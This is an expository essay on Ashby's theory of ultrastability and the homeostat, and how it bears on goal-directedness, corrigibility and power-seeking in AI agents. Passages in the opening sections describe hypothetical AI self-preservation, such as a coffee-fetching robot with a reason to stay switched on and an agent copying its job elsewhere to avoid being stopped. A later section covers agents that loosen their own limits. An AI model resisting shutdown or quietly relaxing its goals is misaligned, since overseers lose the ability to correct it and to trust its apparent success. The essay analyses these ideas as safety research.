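# Ultrastability and essential variables as a model of goal-directed AI

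## Feedback, goals and three questions about AI agents

Ultrastability is a theory of how an animal or a machine can arrive at behaviour that keeps it going, when nobody has built that behaviour into it. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed it in the 1940s and set it out in his book *Design for a Brain* (1952). AI systems now raise a related puzzle, because engineers train them instead of programming them line by line, and the trained systems often seem to have goals that no one wrote in. Whether Ashby's theory helps with that puzzle depends on some older ideas about feedback, of which a thermostat is the simplest example.

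### Thermostats, bodies and purpose

A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature, its set point. Suppose the set point is 20°C and someone opens a window. The cold air is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the set point. The thermostat registers the fall and turns up the heating, and if the room then gets too warm it turns the heating down. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the correction runs against the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a paper that applies such ideas to AI, give the textbook form:

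*u* = *K*(*r* − *y*)

Here *r* is the set point, *y* the measured temperature, *K* the strength of the device's reaction and *u* the correction. With a set point of 20°C, a room at 18°C gets twice the extra heat of a room at 19°C. The device responds only to the error, so it needs no information about the window.

A feedback system's stability depends on how its parts connect. In the gas thermostat Ashby describes, heat expands a capsule, which moves a lever that closes the gas tap and shrinks the flame. If one part is fitted backwards, heat makes the flame grow instead. Ashby remarks that nobody could then put a limit on the temperature without bringing in new topics, such as the melting point of the solder. Even if a designer sets five of the six links in that chain, the sixth still determines whether the whole is stable. Parts joined at random would have an even chance of working, and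 the odds usually get worse as the number of variables grows.

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926 for the way a living body keeps its internal conditions steady. Textbooks tend to explain it as a thermostat with a set point, but Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace that picture to the cyberneticists, the mid-century students of control in machines and animals. Cannon himself described ranges. Human temperature normally moves between 36.3°C and 37.3°C over a day. Blood glucose varies between about 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre; above that the body stores the surplus, below it the liver releases more, and serious symptoms appear only near 45. The difference between a range and a set point affects behaviour, because a device with a set point has something to correct at almost every moment, whereas a system with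 a permitted range can remain inactive while it is inside that range.

During the Second World War, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that feedback might explain purpose as well as how a body keeps its temperature. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one.

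The resulting paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), classifies behaviour by what an outside observer can see and ignores internal structure. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes on its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no final condition. The paper calls purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if the remaining distance to the goal steers it while it is under way. Strictly, only this narrower class is equivalent to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A frog's strike at a fly, for example, may be too fast to correct midway and still be purposeful. The paper is not entirely consistent, since it also allows that all purposeful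 behaviour may require negative feedback, and Bechtel and Bich report it as making this stronger claim.

This definition is deliberately broad, so a thermostat has a purpose, and so does a person lifting a glass of water. But it doesn't explain how a system gets the right feedback, which was Ashby's problem. Some feedback is built in by a designer, as in a thermostat, or by natural selection, as in shivering. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time has no such built-in feedback to guide it. It may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits at a distance where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns up or dies down.

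Ashby introduced essential variables to explain what improves when an animal learns. These are the few quantities that must stay within limits for the animal to survive. Blood pressure is one, because a fall from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury soon kills, but hair length is not. In his account, behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, and learning is the change from a kitten's unadaptive behaviour to a cat's adaptive behaviour.

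### How AI systems learn and act

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are usually random when training starts. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one. The training program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the loss, then changes all the weights slightly. Gradient descent repeats this step many times, each time replacing θ with θ − η∇*L*(θ), where θ stands for the weights, *L* for the loss and η for the step size. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Because the loss scores only outputs, two networks can do equally well on the training examples but compute their answers in essentially different ways and give different answers on new examples, as Pepin Lehalleur,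 Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat*. A network's training score therefore doesn't reveal its goal, if it has one.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action in some state, and the training program returns a numerical score, called the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the small grid worlds of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a state is a square and an action is a step up, down, left or right. Reinforcement learning in such a world might give a reward of 1 at the goal square and adjust the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The reward is used during training, but the resulting policy may not represent the reward or the goal square. *Goal-Directedness*, an entry on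 LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research appears, uses the word "implicit" for cases where a policy brings about a certain state without representing that state as a goal.

A language-model agent is a language model in a loop with tools. A user states an objective, the model writes out an action such as a command to run, and ordinary software carries it out. The result is added to the model's input, and the model produces the next action. An agent repairing a program might read a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Wang and colleagues describe this loop in cybernetic terms, with the accumulated text as the system's state, the model as the regulator and the tool results as the feedback. The model's weights usually stay fixed during the loop. Something like correction therefore occurs in two places, quickly in the accumulated text and slowly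 in training, and the distinction matters for any comparison with Ashby.

### Three questions

A trained system is goal-directed to the degree that its tendency to bring about some outcome explains or predicts its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this. In its example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. The measure is how much better than chance one can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it is trying, with some degree of competence, to get the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), one that goes there 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how far the outcome is from being an accident and doesn't distinguish seeking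 the cheese from avoiding it.

The goals of real agents are harder to identify. Arghal and colleagues put a language-model agent into a maze where a locked door blocked the way, and it fetched the key every time. Then they removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but in 17% it picked up the useless key, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. The behaviour alone does not show whether collecting keys is one of the agent's goals or a habit triggered by seeing a key, and Arghal and colleagues write that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The difficulty is an old one, and the 1943 paper already conceded that its phrase "may be interpreted" was vague.

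Will the system let people correct it? Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let its operators correct, retarget or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. Suppose an operator stops the program-repairing agent halfway because it is working on the wrong program. A corrigible agent stops without first copying its unfinished job to another machine to keep the work going, however useful the work is. The usual definition goes back to Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes it as cooperating with correction despite incentives to resist, and reports that whether this is achievable in a system capable enough to resist remains an open question. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also requires that any further agents the system builds respect shutdown commands. *Trustworthy Agentic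 AI* (2026) distinguishes the corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from the submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones.

The effect of an operator's correction depends largely on whether it reaches the system as a new setting or as another disturbance. For example, turning down a thermostat cools the room, but if someone opens a window to cool it and leaves the dial alone, the heating counteracts the cooling.

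Another question is whether an agent will seek power as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot fetch coffee after someone has switched it off. It has this reason even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. The best-known sources for the thesis are Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom's version concerns things that help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The usual candidates include survival, resources, information and keeping one's present goals. An agent that protects its goals from change has a reason to resist correction, which connects this question to the previous one.

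*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) names two philosophers, Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad, who find the existing arguments for the power-seeking thesis inadequate. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It predicts more where an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. This analysis assumes an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value. Much of the interest in Ashby comes from asking how much of the analysis still holds for an agent that only has to keep a few quantities within limits.

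### Four accounts of a goal

The answers depend on how one defines a goal. In Ashby's account, a system has essential variables to keep within limits, and it switches from one way of behaving to another until it reaches one that keeps them there. He built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate this. The standard account in decision theory identifies an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns a fixed score to each outcome, and the agent maximizes the expected score. Shard theory, which comes from alignment researchers, holds that training leaves a system with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in the kind of situation where reward reinforced it. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an action earns reward by reducing drive, the distance between the body's internal state and its set points.

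These accounts are not equally established in AI research. Ultrastability is an old theory of animal adaptation, but its use for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, is recent and little studied. The most direct application, published by Wang and colleagues in May 2026, is mainly concerned with keeping a language-model agent reliable, so that it doesn't drift off its task over thousands of steps. It also changes the theory by adding a slow outer loop that redraws the limits when the agent keeps breaching them. Ashby treated the limits as given for each species, so a cat that keeps getting burned cannot raise the temperature its skin can tolerate.

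Roland Pihlakas's essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, which is closer to the safety questions, argues that an agent with bounded, homeostatic goals would have little incentive to stop people from giving it new ones, because its design assumes that its targets may change. This argument is about changing an agent's targets, whereas Ashby's theory is mainly about how a system arrives at internal connections that keep its essential variables within limits.

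## How Ashby's ultrastable system finds a stable way of behaving

Ashby's standard problem was how a kitten learns to sit at a comfortable distance from a fire. He refused to explain an action by the good it would later do the animal, because apparent purpose was what he wanted to explain. He assumed that an animal does, at each moment, the only thing its physical and chemical state allows. He then had to explain why the changes that experience makes in such a mechanism are usually improvements.

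This is hard because whether one part of the nervous system is doing the right thing depends on what the other parts are doing and on the surroundings. Ashby's example is an engine driver with a hand on the throttle. Bending the elbow closes the throttle, so it is the right response to a red light. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, bending the elbow opens the throttle, and the same nerve impulses to the same muscles are now a mistake. Heredity can't settle all these relations in advance. By Ashby's count, a human being has about 50,000 genes and 10 billion neurons, so the genes can fix only general rules, which then have to produce the detailed connections in each animal. Ashby restated the problem by asking what sort of thermostat, assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it kept a steady temperature.

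### Fields, settings and jumps

Ashby treats the animal and its surroundings as a single system and describes it by a list of measurable quantities, the main variables. For the kitten and the fire, these might be the distance between them and the temperature of the kitten's skin. The values of the variables at one instant make up a state. From any starting state, the system passes through a sequence of other states, called a line of behaviour. A field is the collection of lines from every possible starting state. Ashby suggests that readers who find the word "field" strange can replace it with "typical way of behaving". He draws a field for dogs that had lost a lot of blood and then gone on to a standard diet. Its axes are body weight and haemoglobin, and arrows show how these changed week by week in dogs from four different starting conditions.

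In these terms, behaviour is adaptive if its field is stable in the region where all the essential variables are within their limits, so a line starting in that region never leaves it. When the kitten learns, a stable field replaces an unstable one.

Ashby applies this definition to much of human life. In a motor car, for example, the roof keeps the skin dry, the springs reduce the stress on the bones, and the brakes prevent the much greater stress of a collision. He is less sure about the higher human activities. He asks whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was the better adapted of the two, calls the question hard to answer, and says he is dealing mainly with simpler creatures.

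A pendulum shows what can make a field change. Its angle and speed at one moment determine how it will swing next, but only for a given length of string. If the string is 60 centimetres long instead of 40, the same angle and speed lead to a different swing. The length is a setting rather than one of the main variables, but it determines their field. Ashby argues that a changed field is, in turn, evidence that a setting has changed somewhere. An experimenter can change a pendulum's string, but nobody adjusts the kitten's settings from outside, so they have to change through the working of the system itself. They also have to stay constant between changes, or the kitten would have no regular behaviour.

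A step-function is a quantity that stays constant for a time and then jumps. For example, the resistance of an electric fuse is low until the fuse blows, and then very high. A critical state is one at which the jump happens, such as the current that blows the fuse or the length at which a rubber band snaps. Real jumps take time, but they count as instantaneous if they are fast compared with everything else under study. Ashby says such jumps are common and that people usually call them breakages. Machines that run too fast, too hot or at too high a voltage tend to change suddenly, and he sees no reason for the nervous system to be an exception.

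An ultrastable system is fully deterministic, because each jump follows from the state of the whole system, but it may not look so. An observer who records the step-functions and the main variables finds one permanent field. If the step-functions are hidden, the main variables appear to behave regularly in one way and later, for no visible reason, just as regularly in another. Ashby thought this could reconcile people who regard living things as strictly determined with people who think them capable of spontaneous change.

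Ashby also thought he could prove that animals contain step-functions. Suppose a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning. Something must have changed overnight but stayed constant during each series of tests, or the results would not have been regular, so it behaved as a step-function. Ashby later had doubts. The online index to his journals at ashby.info, under *step mechanism*, lists a 1952 entry on faults in the first "proof", a 1955 entry on ultrastability without step-mechanisms and a 1957 entry on whether they are necessary. It is safer to take the book as showing that step-functions are enough for this kind of adaptation, leaving open whether every adaptive system has them.

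### The search from field to field

A step-function determines the field, and it jumps when the field carries the main variables to a critical state. Each jump produces a new field, and if that field also leads to a critical state, another jump follows. The jumps stop when the system has a field that does not lead from its present state to a critical state. Ashby calls such a field terminal. An ultrastable system is a deterministic system that works in this way and has so many step-functions that the supply of new fields is practically unlimited.

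In modern notation, with *x* for the main variables and *s* for the settings, the scheme is

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *s*)

where *s* stays constant until *x* reaches a critical state and then jumps to another value. Each value of *s* gives one field.

Ashby works through a case with two main variables, so each field can be drawn as arrows on a flat diagram. The critical states form a closed boundary around the middle of the diagram, and the system starts inside this boundary, at a point X.

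In field I, the arrows lead from X out to the boundary, which the system reaches at Y. A step-function then jumps, and field II replaces field I. The system is still at Y, but the arrows there now lead to another critical state at Z. The next jump produces field III, which contains a stable resting state, a point where arrows converge and movement stops. But the arrows at Z lead further out instead, so the system reaches another critical state, and another jump replaces field III with field IV. In field IV, the arrows run from Z back into the region and end at a resting state. The system stops there, no further critical state occurs, and field IV remains.

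The principle of ultrastability generalizes this example. Ashby writes that an ultrastable system "acts selectively towards the fields of the main variables", discarding fields that lead it to a critical state and keeping the first one that doesn't. If the critical states surround a region, the fields that last are the ones that are stable within it. Ashby concedes that one can devise odd fields that last without being stable, but he expects practical factors to make them unimportant. The process resembles natural selection in that an unstable way of behaving brings about its own replacement, just as animals that die before breeding leave no descendants.

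The system tests a field only along the one path that starts from its current state. As the loss of field III shows, a field that would have worked well from X can fail because the system was at Z when the field took effect. A field that passes from one state may also fail after the next disturbance. The system doesn't compare fields, either. It keeps field IV because that was the first to pass, and there may be many better ones among the combinations it never reached.

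### The homeostat

Ashby wanted an independent check on this logical argument, so he built the homeostat, a machine designed to meet the definition of an ultrastable system. He completed it in March 1948.

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that can swing to either side. The four angles are the main variables. A wire on each magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage in the wire depends on the magnet's angle. A valve circuit turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the angle. Each unit sends its current to coils that act on the other three magnets, and it can also act on its own. The force on the first magnet is then approximately

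*a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄

where the *x*'s are the four angles and each *a* gives the direction and strength of one connection. There is a similar sum for each of the other magnets. One control sets the direction of a connection and another its strength, which makes 32 controls for 16 connections. With some combinations the magnets move to the centre and come back there when somebody pushes them. With others they swing away faster and faster.

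When set by hand, the homeostat is an ordinary system that may or may not be stable. To make it ultrastable, Ashby routed connections through four stepping switches, one for each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, giving 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. He took the values from a published table of random numbers to avoid unknowingly building in a solution. A switch steps at regular intervals while, and only while, its magnet is deflected by about 45 degrees or more from the centre. The switch positions are the step-functions, and the 45-degree deviations are the critical states. The magnets' angles also serve as the machine's essential variables, since the switches keep them within limits.

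In the simplest run, one magnet fed back into itself through its switch. If inertia is ignored, its movement follows d*x*/d*t* = *sx*, so a negative *s* brings the magnet back to the centre and a positive *s* drives it away. Ashby began with a value that worked, and showed this by pushing the magnet aside and letting it return. He then reversed the polarity of the connection, so the feedback pushed the magnet away from the centre. When the magnet passed its critical angle, the switch moved to a new value, which happened to restore stability. After another reversal, the switch went through three values that failed before the fourth brought the magnet back.

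With two units, Ashby set the effect of magnet 1 on magnet 2 by hand and let a switch in unit 1 set the effect of magnet 2 on magnet 1. When he reversed the connection he controlled, both magnets moved further and further from their central positions until the switch moved. Its first move restored stability. When he pushed magnet 2, magnet 1 now moved in the opposite direction instead of the same direction as before, because the switch had reversed the other connection, which compensated for his reversal. When he repeated the procedure, the switch needed three moves to restore stability.

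In one run, Ashby connected three units in a ring. Magnet 1 acted on 2 through a switch, 2 acted on 3 through a hand control, and 3 acted on 1 through a fixed connection that reversed the movement. The ring is stable only if a push comes back round in the opposite direction. If + stands for a link that preserves direction and − for one that reverses it, the ring began as (+)(+)(−) = −, which is stable. Ashby then reversed the hand control, which gave (+)(−)(−) = + and made the ring unstable. The switch moved until the link from 1 to 2 also reversed direction, which gave (−)(−)(−) = − and made the ring stable again. The switch compensated for a change elsewhere in the ring by responding only to a magnet's deviation. No part of the machine registered which link Ashby had changed.

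Ashby saw the same pattern in surgical experiments on monkeys. Marina detached two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached them crosswise, so that the muscle for looking outwards now pulled the eye inwards. After the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. Sperry crossed the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm. The arm movements were badly uncoordinated at first, but they improved until the animal got about more or less normally. Ashby argues that, for the cerebral cortex, a crossed muscle is no different from a lever rebuilt to need a push instead of a pull. The parallel gives his theory only weak support, because he has to assume that a failure of binocular vision excites the brain enough to change its step-functions, and because any theory in which animals learn from their errors would predict some recovery.

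In another run, Ashby introduced a complication he had thought of only after building the machine. While three units were interacting stably, he joined magnets 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. This made the system unstable. The switches moved until the system reached a new terminal field, and a push confirmed that it was stable. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again.

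The new settings depended on the fibre, just as they depended on the coils and the water troughs. An ultrastable system adapts to whatever is constant around it, including constants that its designer never considered, and nothing in its settings distinguishes an accidental constant from a permanent one. An observer who watched the machine only while the fibre was in place would have had no reason to suspect that its stability depended on the fibre.

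### The autopilot and the six specifications

An ordinary automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, against any roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, a small roll to the right makes the device roll the plane further to the right, and it never corrects the error. Ashby imagines replacing this device with a homeostat fitted with a gyroscope, leaving the ailerons reversed. The homeostat would also make the roll worse at first. But the growing roll would bring it to a critical state, and its settings would then change until they reached a value that brought the plane level. After that, it would correct ordinary disturbances in the usual way. Ashby concludes that the homeostat's stability is of a higher order than that of a system with a single field.

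Ashby's example is a thought experiment, and it assumes conditions that favor his machine. He writes that one could "safely" connect an ultrastable autopilot to the ailerons at random, but this is true only if the critical angle of roll is well below the angle at which the plane is lost, and if the autopilot finds a suitable setting before the plane reaches that second angle. How long a blind search takes is a large, separate question.

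Ashby's better argument for ultrastability is that it shortens the specification. To make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, somebody has to adjust at least a thousand settings correctly. An ultrastable system of the same size needs about six decisions. He lists them as the things that an animal's genes would have to provide:

1. The animal and its environment must together form a system whose present state determines its next one.
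2. The system must be actively dynamic.
3. The species must have definite essential variables.
4. There must be step-functions.
5. The critical states of the step-functions must all be similar.
6. The critical states must stand in the right relation to the limits of the essential variables.

None of these rules refers to fires, mazes or ailerons, and a larger system can reuse them, which is why 50,000 genes might be enough. This reduces what someone has to specify beforehand, but the thousand settings still need suitable values, which the system has to find by trial while it is running.

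The sixth item bears on an objection from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it is essential if it can. Ashby partly answers this by using two thresholds. The critical states lie nearer to the normal values than the fatal limits do, so the settings begin to change while the animal is still alive. For example, a kitten's skin hurts before it is badly burned. This explains how the animal can survive, but it makes "essential" harder to apply to machines. A homeostat is in no danger when its magnets are 50 degrees from the centre, and its limits matter only because Ashby wired the relays to respond to them.

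### Fixed limits, changing behaviour and a blind rule

When people talk about a system's goal they may mean the conditions that it has to meet, the behaviour by which it meets them, or the process that found the behaviour. These come apart in Ashby's account. The limits are there before the search begins. Natural selection has set them for a cat, and the builder sets them for a homeostat, and the search does not alter them. (Something outside the search can move the critical states and so change what the system seeks, which matters for whether such a system would accept correction.)

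The search changes only the behaviour, not the limits, and very different behaviours can satisfy the same limits. In the ring of three magnets, the switch ended up with the opposite connection from the one it started with, but the magnets stayed within the same 45 degrees in both cases. An observer could not have predicted from the limits alone what the homeostat would do after the reversal.

The system changes its behaviour blindly. Ashby defines trial and error by five conditions. The organism makes trials only when something irritates it, each trial lasts for a finite time, the trials continue while the irritation does, and they stop at the first one that relieves it. The remaining condition is that a new trial is "not specially related to the preceding, nor better than it, but only different". A failed trial therefore shows only that it failed, not which setting was at fault or in which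 direction to change it.

Ashby's example from nature is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached to a tube. The biologist H. S. Jennings let grains of carmine dye drift onto one. At first it kept feeding. Then it bent to one side, and when the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs that draw in water. When this also failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. If it met more grains when it came out, it contracted again at once. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it broke loose and swam away to build a new tube.

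This fits the theory fairly well, though the sequence was less haphazard than the homeostat's random numbers. Jennings found that the animal usually bent before it reversed its cilia, and that it tried these mild responses before it abandoned its home. Evolution seems to have put the responses in a sensible order. The order is still blind in Ashby's sense, because it does not depend on what would work against this particular cloud of grains.

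An experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer is closer to ordinary learning. He put rats in a box with an electrified metal floor and a pedal that switched off the current. A rat would jump, run, squeal and bite the grill until it eventually pressed the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal when the shock began. On Ashby's account, intense stimulation keeps changing step-functions in the rat's brain until the connections from skin to muscle make the rat press the pedal when shocked. The rat need not represent the pedal as a means to an end. Ashby shows that his mechanism would produce the changes Mowrer saw, but he does not show that rats contain it.

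### The 1960 edition and the two loops

Ashby revised the book heavily for its second edition in 1960. According to the publisher's description, reproduced on the web page *Books : reviews*, the presentation is clearer and simpler and much of the content is rewritten. Ashby renamed step-functions "step-mechanisms" and retitled the chapter "The Absolute System" as "The State-determined System", a plainer name for a system whose present state determines its next one. The homeostat, which had been one section of a chapter in 1952, got its own chapter, *The Homeostat* (1960).

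The more important change is in the definition of ultrastability, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes from the new edition. In 1952 Ashby started from fields and critical states, leaving the reader to work out where the feedback was, but in 1960 he started from two feedbacks. One runs continuously between the environment and the "reacting part", the part of the organism that produces behaviour. The other is intermittent and much slower, and runs from the environment to certain further variables. When, and only when, these variables pass outside given limits, the step-mechanisms change value. The new values then determine how the reacting part responds to the environment.

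Ashby's ultrastable system has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop makes an experienced cat move back from a fire that has flared up. The outer loop changes how a kitten responds to fires after it gets burned. In the homeostat, the currents between the magnets form the inner loop, and the relays and stepping switches form the outer loop.

The principle is the same in the 1952 and 1960 editions. The autopilot passage that Principia Cybernetica Web quotes from 1960 is almost word for word the one from 1952, with "step-mechanisms" in place of "step-functions". The outer loop changes the settings that produce behaviour, but not the limits that trigger the loop. Di Paolo likewise says that essential variables that go out of bounds change the parameters of the behaving subsystem, and that the whole system has adapted if it then finds a new equilibrium.

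In the notation above, Ashby's outer loop changes *s* and leaves the limits on the essential variables unchanged. Wang and colleagues wrongly attribute to him their own arrangement, in which the outer loop changes those limits. They write Ω for the permitted region, the set of states in which the essential variables are within their limits, and their outer loop "restructures Ω itself".

Suppose a heating system has to keep a room between 18°C and 22°C, but the room stays at 14°C. An outer loop like Ashby's would try one new connection after another between the thermometer and the heaters until the room warmed to within that range. If the outer loop could also change the range, it might lower the minimum to 12°C. It would then stop trying new connections while the room was still at 14°C.

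Wang and colleagues designed their version to stop long-running agents from drifting off their task. The inner loop periodically puts the original instructions back into the model's input, and starts a new plan when the agent approaches the boundary of its goal. When the goal itself seems inadequate, the outer loop may reformulate it, divide it into new sub-goals or ask a human overseer to clarify it. Some tasks are impossible as stated, and an agent that could only try new methods would waste a great deal of effort on them. Wang and colleagues also warn that an agent that confuses routine maintenance of a goal with revision of it will become either too rigid or prone to uncontrolled drift.

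Their design may be good, but it rearranges Ashby's parts. Ashby's outer loop switches the system from one way of behaving to another, which is closest to the re-planning in their inner loop. Their outer loop redraws the agent's limits, which Ashby's system never does. This difference affects what an observer can conclude when the agent settles down. If Ashby's search comes to rest within the critical states, the system has found behaviour that meets the original limits, at least under present conditions. An agent that can redraw its own limits may have stopped because it improved its behaviour or because it loosened its limits, and an observer has to check the limits to find out which.

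## What blind search can find, and how long it takes

An ultrastable system keeps the first behaviour it finds that is stable under present conditions. Ashby tested what happens when the environment alternates between two conditions. He let the homeostat search as usual but controlled one connection himself, reversing it from time to time. An early reversal made the machine unstable, and a stepping switch moved to a new position, which happened to give stability with the connection either way round. Later reversals moved no switches, and when Ashby pushed the magnets, they returned to the centre in both conditions, though by slightly different movements.

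The machine needs no memory of either environment to do this. If a setting works in only one environment, the next reversal sends the magnets to a critical state and the machine loses the setting, so only a setting that works in both lasts. Ashby suggests that an animal could arrive at one behaviour for two circumstances in this way, and mentions the snake, whose way of moving suits both undergrowth and water.

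### The arithmetic

This kind of luck runs out quickly. Suppose, as Ashby does, that any given setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it suits two environments is then 1 in 100, and the chance that it suits *N* environments is 1 in 10<sup>*N*</sup>. The average wait grows in proportion. If the system needs one second to find a setting for one environment, it needs

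*t* = (1/10) × 10<sup>*N*</sup> seconds

to find one for *N*. Three environments take about a minute and a half, ten take about 32 years, and twenty take 3.2 billion centuries. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a machine that made its trials a million times faster could cope with only six more environments in the same time.

The formula assumes that the environments' demands are independent. If two environments make similar demands, a setting that suits one will probably suit the other, and the wait is shorter than the formula gives. If they make opposite demands, there may be no setting that suits both. For example, when a single magnet feeds back into itself, reversing the connection makes every stabilizing value destabilizing, so no value works both before and after the reversal. The alternating run could succeed because the homeostat had other connections. If magnet 1 acts on magnet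 2 but magnet 2 hardly acts back, reversing the link makes little difference to stability. Ashby's figures are best read as showing how fast the wait grows when the demands are many and unrelated.

The same problem arises with a single complicated environment, which is in effect many demands at once. Ashby considers whether a homeostat with a hundred units could adapt, and concludes that for practical purposes a very large one has no chance. If people, like homeostats, had to wait for one field to give them all their adult adaptation at once, they "would wait for ever", but a child almost always acquires that adaptation within twenty years.

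### Other failures, and Ashby's reply

Ashby calls search time the most serious difficulty, but he admits several others. One is that the critical states may not lie in the right relation to the limits of the essential variables. The system then "may seek an inappropriate goal", or do nothing while an essential variable gets dangerously close to its limit. An animal spits out strychnine because it tastes intensely bitter, but will swallow a tasteless poison. Ashby also cites Boyd and Nie's 1949 report of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a baby she had fractured and dislocated an arm without complaint, and her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

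This failure bears on what the system's goal is, because the search responds only to the critical states. If bitterness triggers a change of behaviour, the search can find behaviour that avoids bitterness. Whether that behaviour also avoids poison depends on how consistently bitterness and poison occur together in the animal's surroundings.

The search can also avoid a danger only if there is some warning of it. Ashby imagines connecting the homeostat to a relay that does nothing until the magnets pass through one particular state, then releases a powerful spring that drags them away from the centre. The machine would take no step to avoid that state, because nothing goes wrong before the magnets reach it. A pike chasing minnows runs into a glass plate for much the same reason, and a good trap works because it gives no sign of danger until it closes.

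The builder also has to set the delay between trials, because the search doesn't find it. The homeostat's switches could move only about once every two or three seconds. A much shorter delay might make the machine abandon a good setting before the magnets had time to return, and a much longer one might let a bad setting do serious damage.

Ashby treats these faults as evidence for his theory. He writes that the designer of a calculating machine wants it to outperform the brain, whereas Ashby's own aim is to copy the brain, so a model that fails where animals fail is a better copy. This argument has some force, but less than he gives it. Any mechanism that learns only from its errors will be helpless against a danger that gives no warning, so the pike example does not favour ultrastability over rival theories of learning. The argument also doesn't help an engineer, who needs the machine to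 work.

Ashby does not defend two further faults in the same way, because here animals do better. Each of the homeostat's trials either fails or succeeds completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. The homeostat also tends to lose earlier adaptations. If it adapts to environment A, then to B, and then meets A again, it usually has to start from nothing, whereas a child who learns what two times three is still remembers two times two.

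### Loosely joined parts

Both faults, and most of the search time, come from Ashby's assumption, made for convenience in the systems discussed so far, that every main variable acts directly on every other. A setting therefore has to suit all of them together. To see how much this matters, he considers the opposite extreme, a collection of small ultrastable systems with no connections between them.

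He illustrates the gain with the last digits on the number plates of passing cars. Someone who wants to see the digits 0 to 9, in order, on ten consecutive cars will wait for about ten billion cars. Someone who can wait for a 0, then for the next 1, then for the next 2, and so on, needs about a hundred, because each digit takes ten cars on average. (Ashby says fifty, but the point is the same.)

In the general comparison, a system has *N* main variables, each with a chance *p* of becoming stable in any one second. The middle column gives Ashby's formulas, and the last column gives their results for a thousand variables with *p* = ½.

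| How the variables settle | Average wait | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/*p*<sup>*N*</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>291</sup> centuries |
| One after another | *N*/*p* | 33 minutes |
| Separately, side by side | of the order of 1/*p* | about 11 seconds |

The total is 11 seconds because about half the remaining variables settle each second, 500 in the first, 250 in the next, and so on until none are left. Ashby gives 8 minutes and half a second for the lower two rows because he multiplied by a half where his formulas divide by it. The error doesn't affect the comparison, since the other time is a number of centuries with enough zeros, he says, to fill about five lines.

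Separate parts also remove the other two faults. If 600 of the thousand variables have settled, the system is partly adapted, and further changes in the remaining 400 do not disturb them. Some animals learn piecemeal like this. Ashby quotes an experiment in which Parker fed a sea anemone on one side of its mouth, alternating meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials that side took only the meat, but the other side still accepted the paper and had to learn the difference separately.

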